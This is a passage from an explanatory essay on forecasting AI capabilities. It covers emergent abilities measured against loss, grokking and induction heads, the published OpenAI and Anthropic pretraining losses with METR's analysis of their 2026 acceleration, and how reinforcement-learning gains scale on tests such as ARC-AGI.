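In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found jumps that remained under graded scores. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. When they plotted scores against loss instead of size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, the GSM8K school mathematics problems and their Chinese translation), scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

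On the two exams, the probability models gave the correct option also stayed flat until that point. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues showed that this did not reflect knowledge. With four options, a model that always gives each one 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, while a model that is certain of a wrong answer scores 2. A model can therefore improve its score a great deal just by becoming less confident, and no model above the threshold did better than 0.75. This weakens the evidence from LaMDA, although Du and colleagues used different models and tasks.

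If compute predicts loss and loss predicts ability, a forecaster who knows the loss at which an ability appears can work out roughly how much compute it needs. But researchers found the threshold of 2.2 only after models had crossed it, and it applies only to that training text and tokeniser. OpenAI has since tied some abilities of its own models to levels of loss, on a scale with the same limitation. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that a realistic change to the training data, the task or the experimental set-up can completely change the relation between loss and scores. Scores get worse with scale on some tasks and show no trend on others.

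In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict thresholds before models reached them. They used finetuning, which is further training on examples of one task. Finetuned models rose above chance earlier, at a higher loss, and more examples moved that point earlier still. They measured this shift in models with 3 billion parameters, nearly all of which scored at chance without finetuning. They then extrapolated back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, and checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

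| Test | Compute of the first successful model, relative to the largest needed for the forecast | Warning if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 11 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 10 months |
| CoLA (grammatical judgements) | 2.3× | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 5 months |

These warnings are useful but don't reach far ahead. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's abilities using models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but for tasks that smaller models could already partly do. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, and that margin can cover a wide range of model sizes. For APPS, a difficult programming test, they forecast that models would start to beat chance at a loss only 0.15 below that of the largest model in Meta's LLaMA 2 series, a difference equivalent to growing from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion.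 They had no larger model in the series to check this against.

### Luck in training

Most studies of scale train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models. Those of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs did well and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A researcher with one run per size could see a jump or a smooth climb, depending on the seeds.

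The two groups remained separate when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score based on loss, so the split did not come from how they marked answers. There was also a real minimum size, since no model with fewer than three layers succeeded. But in a plot of the most common result at each size, the jump came well above that minimum.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset the last layer of the half-billion-parameter model and retrained it 80 times on text that included 10% MMLU questions. Some runs learned to answer in the required format, and others stayed near 0%. A model three times as large learned it every time. Retraining a damaged model on a question format is a poor substitute for pretraining 80 models from scratch, which would have cost far more. If the result does hold for frontier models,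 they warn, a company that trains its largest model once may miss an ability by bad luck, and a forecast should give the probability that the ability appears.

### Plateaus within a single training run

A single model's scores can also stall and then jump during training. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on simple mathematical operations. The networks memorised their training examples but still did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, some went from chance to perfect scores on new examples, an effect called grokking. They needed more training when the dataset was smaller.

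*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how such a network did modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 is 2. The network turned numbers into rotations around a circle and combined the rotations. The parts that did this grew steadily throughout the plateau, though test accuracy did not show it, and training later removed the parts that held memorised answers.

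This explanation is less helpful for prediction because, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive such internal measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. The length of the plateau also depends on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tasks.

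Language models usually see most of their training text only a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise it first. Two studies still report something similar. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) followed models with 35 to 130 million parameters, which became accurate on familiar examples of a grammatical pattern before they handled less familiar ones. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that performance on new tasks can change after the training loss has flattened, so a flat loss curve doesn't prove that learning has stopped.

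The best-studied jump in language models is the formation of induction heads. Attention heads are the parts of a Transformer that select which earlier tokens to use for the next prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. These heads form abruptly during training, and the model becomes much better at learning from its prompt at about the same time. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports the view that many emergent abilities come from predictable growth in learning from prompts, combined with training to follow instructions. If so, a few general skills could explain jumps on many separate tests.

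*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined such jumps in Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training. The study used models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. The ability to repeat a sequence appeared suddenly and at unpredictable times, but earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smallest models never acquired it.

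For several abilities, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and put them into the copy of the model saved just before it. This gave that copy most of the ability, so the rest of what the task needed was already in place. In a separate toy problem, a model stalled repeatedly as it searched for the right patterns, but learned almost at once when they were supplied. More training or a larger model shortens that search, and a longer input lengthens it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simplified model, the training time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

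The transplant by Baherwani and colleagues needs patterns from a model that already has the ability, so it can't be used to forecast when the ability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to predict when an induction head will form in a particular run from an earlier change inside the model. It also includes runs in which the head could not form, to measure false alarms. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one preprint about a mechanism that researchers already understood.

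### Many small jumps and a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the smooth loss curve is made up of many such jumps. The paper assumes that a model learns separate skills or facts, starting with the most useful, and either has or lacks each one. If the k-th skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then a model with the first n skills has a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α). The model gains each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills, each needed so rarely, that the average loss falls along a power law.

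An experiment with an artificial dataset showed that average loss can follow a power law even when the loss on each task stays flat and then drops. The dataset contained 500 small tasks, some of which appeared much more often than others. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. The drop came at a different point for each task.

The evidence from real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens in the Pythia models whose loss dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions depend on many skills, and acknowledge that smooth learning may be a simpler explanation. When they grouped predictions by the skill that seemed to be involved, the group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 expected from the theory. The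 uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the measurement is compatible with the theory but also with many others.

Later work has kept the idea but revised the details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites 2026 work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden in the average.

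If Michaud and colleagues are right, a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in skills. With the exponent of 0.083 that they measured for Pythia, a model with ten times as many skills would have a loss only 17% lower. It would need ten times the parameters and about 12 times the data, and therefore about 120 times the compute, which would take three years to reach if compute grew 5× a year. The theory also suggests that a particular ability could be forecast by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Nobody has a reliable way to make that estimate for an ability such as planning a research project.

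### What a flat benchmark can tell a forecaster

A score of zero gives only an upper limit on ability. If a model fails all 100 questions on a test, its true success rate could be as high as 3%. On a ten-step task, a 3% success rate is consistent with 70% success on each step. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a method has reached its limit, as GPT-3's developers discovered with Word in Context. Scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI also stayed low for years before reasoning models raised them.

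The easiest way to get early warning of a new ability is to ask each question many times and plot the success rate on a logarithmic scale. In the ten-step example, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% increases success on the whole task 29-fold, from 0.1% to 3%, which is hard to see on an ordinary chart. This method requires thousands of attempts and at least an occasional success. If the model never succeeds, the tester can score the steps separately or measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The probability is useful only if a rise reflects more than better-calibrated guessing.

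When those measures are flat too, finetuning may still reveal an ability that would otherwise appear only with a few times more compute. If it reveals nothing, and larger models trained in the same way do no better, there is much stronger evidence that the method is exhausted. Even then, the evidence covers only one training recipe, and PaLM succeeded on those 14 tasks at a smaller scale because of a better recipe.

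## OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2022 to 2026

In late 2024, journalists and well-known researchers reported that pretraining had stopped producing large improvements. Outsiders could not check this because AI companies kept the pretraining losses of their largest models secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its losses since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed twelve days later. OpenAI's loss barely changed between 2023 and the end of 2025, then fell quickly in 2026.

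### Reports of a limit in late 2024

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, cites reports by Bloomberg and The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs. OpenAI's new model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A new version of Google's Gemini fell short of the company's expectations. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its generation, by the end of the year, then removed the date from its website.

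The same month, Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's builders and a co-founder of OpenAI, told a large machine-learning conference that the pretraining era was ending. In *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models* (Lee), Dean Ball summarises Sutskever's reason as a lack of new internet text. If that was right, pretraining had reached its limit and more chips would have helped very little. Lambert, who trains language models at the Allen Institute for AI, added that Sutskever had only declared the end of pretraining "as we know it".

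The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the reports. It wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had improved as much as its size would suggest, and that Anthropic had used it to write training data and grade answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with Orion. The prices make this plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a company has little reason to sell a large model if it can transfer most of that model's ability to a small one.

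Customers would have seen a long run of small models under either explanation, but the two imply different losses for a much larger model. If pretraining had reached its limit, that model would have had about the same loss as its predecessor.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reports that OpenAI used more computing power and data for GPT-4.5 than for any earlier release, but said in a white paper that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o (the company's standard model) and o3-mini (a small reasoning model).

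| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| Science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and by a wide margin on factual knowledge. The smaller o3-mini did much better than GPT-4.5 in competition mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-4.5 led on another programming test, SWE-Lancer Diamond, by 32.6% to 10.8%. In OpenAI's own comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's for 57% to 63% of queries, a modest advantage for the company's largest model. OpenAI also warned that GPT-4.5 was too expensive to replace GPT-4o and that it might not keep offering the model to developers.

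These results supported both sides. Axios wrote in *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) that pretraining had "begun to offer diminishing returns". In The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, called the model proof that scaling could continue. The Decoder also noted that Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in many areas, and suggested that GPT-4.5's training data were part of the reason. The model's knowledge ended in October 2023, and developers had since become much better at producing synthetic data, which is training text written by other models.

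OpenAI then stopped making its main models larger for a while. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Someone who knew only this and how GPT-4.5 was received could reasonably have believed that progress from pretraining was over.

### The published losses

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the GPT-4.5 team already preferred loss and perplexity to task-based benchmarks, so OpenAI did not pick the measure in 2026 to make recent progress look good.

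The first two losses below are approximate values from OpenAI. The others come from a Chinese news report by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss, L, into e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
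| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. The loss began improving again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4.5.

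Several points on the plateau are probably not independent. The reasoning model o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, 0.904, and o3's is only 0.002 lower. Developers make a reasoning model by further training an existing pretrained model, so OpenAI most likely reused one pretrained model or trained very similar ones. In that case, the many models on the plateau came from only a few pretraining runs. The plateau then shows that OpenAI released little new pretraining in those years, but not that it repeatedly tried and failed to lower the loss.

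### METR's two lines

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published an analysis of the 13 losses, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the internal model, whose loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. That gap equals slightly more than two months of progress at the new rate, so the internal model is roughly where one would expect an unreleased model to be.

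The factor of seven is uncertain because the second line covers only about nine months. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the acceleration as 4 to 10 times. The estimate also depends heavily on how one treats GPT-4.5, the model with the lowest loss before 2026.

Among the models that set a new record, how much the fall in loss sped up depends on the starting model. From GPT-3.5, dated to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.114 in 27 months. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it fell by 0.115 in 21 months, which is only 30% faster. Starting from GPT-4 instead, the loss fell by 0.018 a year before GPT-4.5 and 0.066 a year after it, almost four times as fast.

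METR's larger figure comes partly from the cheaper models that followed GPT-4.5. OpenAI returned to a loss of about 0.90 and stayed there through GPT-5.2, so part of the 2026 improvement only recovered the level of February 2025. The fall from there to 0.761 is still remarkable, because most of it happened within 2026. But the series looks more like the result of OpenAI postponing one kind of investment and then resuming it than of a change in an underlying law in February.

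### What held the loss up, and what brought it down

GPT-4.5 is the best evidence about the plateau because it is the one model from those years that OpenAI is known to have made much larger. Its loss was 0.028, or 3%, below GPT-4o's. OpenAI hasn't published its training compute, but it wrote in the announcement of new abilities "with every new order of magnitude of compute", which suggests that it used roughly ten times as much as for GPT-4. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that ten times the compute, starting from Chinchilla's level, lowers loss by slightly less than 3%. The comparison is rough because the formula describes ordinary text and OpenAI tests on code. Even so, GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the scaling law predicted, although it disappointed many people.

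Pretraining therefore still worked in 2025, but it had become poor value for money. A 3% lower loss required a model that was expensive to train and run, while reasoning training raised scores more cheaply. Hardware wasn't the limit, as the supply of AI chips was more than doubling each year. The plateau counts as one caused by flat compute only in the sense that OpenAI chose to spend its growing compute on other things. A forecaster would not have learned of this choice from chip sales.

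The cause of the 2026 fall in loss is less clear. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.03, as GPT-4.5 suggests, the fall from 0.876 to 0.761 would require almost four orders of magnitude more compute. At the industry's average growth of 5× a year, OpenAI's training runs would have grown by 1.2 orders of magnitude since GPT-4.5, enough for about a third of the fall. But the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08. If that also took ten times the compute, and compute was the only cause, the same growth would explain 85% of the 2026 fall. GPT-4 surely benefited from better methods too, so 85% is probably too high. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the compute for each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a plot of the same losses against training compute. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, compute would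 explain the fall, and if they lay below it, better methods or data would have to.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* also reports this figure. 10²⁶ FLOP is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released three years earlier, and less than a fifth of its estimate for Grok 4. If the training compute of leading models had grown 5× a year from GPT-4's level, it would have been 125 times as large by 2026.

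This is some of the strongest evidence against the claim that progress follows the compute of the largest training runs. It also casts doubt on the 5× figure, because outsiders have to estimate the compute of models whose makers disclose nothing, and McCandlish said their estimates for Anthropic's models tend to be too high. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms. He thinks a company might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any one run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Moravec's claim could therefore be right about a laboratory's total compute even if it is wrong about single runs.

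Changes in training data may also have lowered the loss. Sutskever's argument assumed that useful text came mainly from the internet, but developers have since added synthetic text and changed the proportions of the data they already had. Raschka expects some future gains to come from choices such as how much code to include in training. If OpenAI has already increased that share, its model would predict code better, and its loss on a code test would fall even if the model got no better at anything else. OpenAI has not said how its training data changed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall this explains.

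The remaining explanation for the steep fall is that AI systems helped to design their successors. OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, but it attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, in a footnote reported by Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

METR reached a very different estimate for Anthropic after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out additional computing power as the main cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough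 might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report.

The two accounts are compatible, since they concern different companies and METR measured test scores instead of loss. The timing gives some support to OpenAI's account of how the acceleration started, because a model released in February 2026 depended on decisions that researchers had made months before, when their AI assistants were weaker. AI help is a better explanation for the later models. If it becomes the main cause, the rate of progress will depend on earlier progress as well as on the supply of chips.

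### Could the measure be at fault?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts Ord's explanation but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

Chance alone is unlikely to produce a fall of 0.115, even with a small test set. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of about 1.5, the average has a standard error of about 0.015 over 10,000 tokens and 0.0015 over a million. The true errors are larger because tokens from the same file are not independent. But every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually hard file raises all the losses together. The greater risk is that OpenAI's code is unlike most other text. A model might also have seen something close to the test during training, such as a later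 version of the same program, and OpenAI's models would then have become more familiar with the test without becoming better in general.

The change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, affects the plateau more than the fall. OpenAI used one tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another, with about twice as many different tokens, from GPT-4o onwards. Mowshowitz says it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokeniser cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more information and is harder to predict, so a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss about 5% higher. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 with the new tokeniser, and GPT-4o would show a clear improvement over GPT-4 instead of no progress. The plateau could therefore be partly an artefact of the new tokeniser, and the acceleration correspondingly smaller.

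A tokeniser change could explain the 2026 drop in loss only if the newest models split the same code into about 15% more tokens than GPT-4.5 did. The 2024 change produced longer tokens instead. OpenAI hasn't reported another change, but it could rule out this explanation by publishing the loss per character.

Other training choices also affect the loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers basing limits on AI development on loss and objects, among other things, that developers can easily manipulate it. According to 机器之心's account of his article, they could raise a model's loss without weakening the finished model by changing how training slows down at the end or by adding a second training objective. A company might also make similar changes for ordinary technical reasons, and some of those changes could lower the loss instead.

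METR plotted models by release date, and a company can release a model soon after training it or wait a year. GPT-4.5's training data ended 16 months before its release. If OpenAI released its 2026 models sooner after training, the second line would be steeper than the underlying progress.

### Anthropic's losses

Before December 2026, critics could also object that the pattern came from only one company. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because the test data and units differ.

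| Claude model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Comparing percentage declines removes the difference in units between the two companies' losses, but not the difference in test data. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's loss fell by about 6% a year, compared with about 2% for OpenAI on METR's first line. From Mythos Preview to the November model, Anthropic's loss fell at a rate of about 17% a year, almost the same as OpenAI's rate after February 2026. The companies therefore differ mostly in the earlier period. The estimate of Anthropic's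 recent rate may be a little too high, because it ends with an unreleased model and METR's fit for OpenAI does not.

This makes it much less likely that the pattern in OpenAI's data is purely an artifact. A mistake with a tokeniser or a leaked test file at one company would not have affected the other. But the evidence isn't fully independent, since both companies buy the same kinds of chips, hire from the same group of researchers and could have changed their training data in similar ways. The evidence also weakens the idea of a general limit in 2024. Anthropic's three Sonnet models had identical losses for eight months, but they were mid-sized, and the company says nothing in the published series about the missing Claude 3.5 Opus. A loss figure for that model would be the most direct test of SemiAnalysis's account.

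### From loss to ability

OpenAI links levels of loss to particular abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, was the first model to benefit reliably from working through a problem in steps. The company reports major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity at losses below 0.8. It had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which answered several long-standing questions in quick succession. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

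Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known these levels in advance, so the list is a record of what happened. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found in smaller models have the same weakness. A low loss may also only make an ability possible, while further training determines how much of it appears. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, because o3 had reasoning training.

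For the same reason, a flat loss is weak evidence that AI as a whole has stopped improving, and a steep fall is weak evidence that its abilities have accelerated as much. 机器之心 cites METR's finding that the capabilities index did not accelerate by nearly as much as the factor of 4 to 10 that METR found in OpenAI's loss. One possible reason is that pretraining and reasoning training substitute for each other. If so, abilities would have improved more steadily than either pretraining or reasoning training, because OpenAI relied on reasoning training while its pretraining stood still.

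Pachocki wants companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He did not propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model, and would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models.

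### Extrapolating from either side of the break

In February 2025, a forecaster with OpenAI's private data could have extended METR's first trend line from GPT-4.5's loss. That line falls by 0.022 a year, so the forecast would have had OpenAI reaching a loss of 0.761 in the spring of 2030. OpenAI reached it in November 2026, three and a half years earlier. A forecast based on the growth of the industry's training compute and the gain from GPT-4.5 would have been somewhat closer, at about 0.84 for November 2026, but would still have predicted less than half of the fall.

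Forecasts of the next threshold also depend on this choice of slope. At the rate since February 2026, the loss would fall from the internal model's 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the older rate, reaching those levels would take about a year and a half and almost two and a half years. Neither rate can continue indefinitely, because the loss has a floor. Mint's *Explained* reports OpenAI's view that, near this unknown floor, the loss will fall more slowly while each small improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence. The loss could therefore plateau while abilities were still improving quickly.

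A company may also pause pretraining on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety research. At the recent rate, loss falls by about 2% in six weeks, too little to see on a chart of several years, but a longer pause would produce a flat stretch unrelated to chips, algorithms or data.

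## Reasoning models and the faster gains since September 2024

While OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat, the company turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. With such models, a company can also improve performance by using more compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining and by letting the finished model work longer on each question.

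### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times and the program marks each attempt. Training then makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. If a model solves a mathematics problem in 4 of 16 attempts, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25.

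If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and at 0.1%, the chance is below 2%. The method therefore depends on a pretrained model that can occasionally solve some of the problems, which may be one reason it produced good results only after GPT-4.

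Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance grows with this kind of training. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters. It practised on mathematics problems, and they tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

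R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, the paper's best recipe had a B of about 2. At that value, the model has made 1% of the gain at a tenth of C_mid, 20% at half, 80% at double and 99% at ten times. Almost all the improvement happens within a hundredfold range of compute, whereas pretraining loss in Kaplan's experiments kept falling over more than a ten-millionfold range.

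Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and its forecast closely matched the next 50,000. With their recipe, the ceiling was 61% of test problems solved, give or take about 2 percentage points between repeated runs.

Each ceiling applies to one model trained with one recipe. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised its ceiling, and larger batches of problems also raised it. A much larger model had a higher ceiling too, and surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Many other popular changes, such as reordering the problems, mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. When a training run levels off, a developer with more chips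 can still improve the result by training a larger model or letting the model write more tokens.

A ceiling on the gains from reinforcement learning is hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the performance curve flattens only at a late stage that most training runs never reach. Before that stage, a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, fits about as well as a curve that levels off. Forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and those for coding and planning varied more. According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, so a forecast reliable up to a doubling would have covered less than a third of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

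### The ARC-AGI-1 plateau

François Chollet introduced the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, such as objects falling to the bottom, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them.

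GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) says that developers scaled up their models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. That looks too high. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is roughly 60 times that. Growth of 5× a year for four years would give a factor of 625. But even a sixtyfold increase in compute with almost no gain in score is a long plateau, and GPT-4.5, which was larger still, reached only about 10%, as The Decoder reports.

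Hardware kept improving in these years. The scoring may have hidden some steady gains, because an answer counts only if every cell is right. But other methods did much better under the same scoring. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and all the entries combined solved 49%. In 2024 two teams passed 50% with models that adapted to each puzzle during the test.

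GPT-4o's own results are the strongest sign that the method was at fault. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt reached 50% using GPT-4o with carefully designed prompts. The puzzles may have been easier than those on which it scored 5%, but a tenfold difference is large. Pretraining had given GPT-4o more ability than it could use when it answered immediately.

In December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced the results of a preview version of o3 on 100 private puzzles.

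| Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The model's costs are estimates based on the price of a later product, o3-pro. Chollet and colleagues give earlier estimates of $200 and $20,000.

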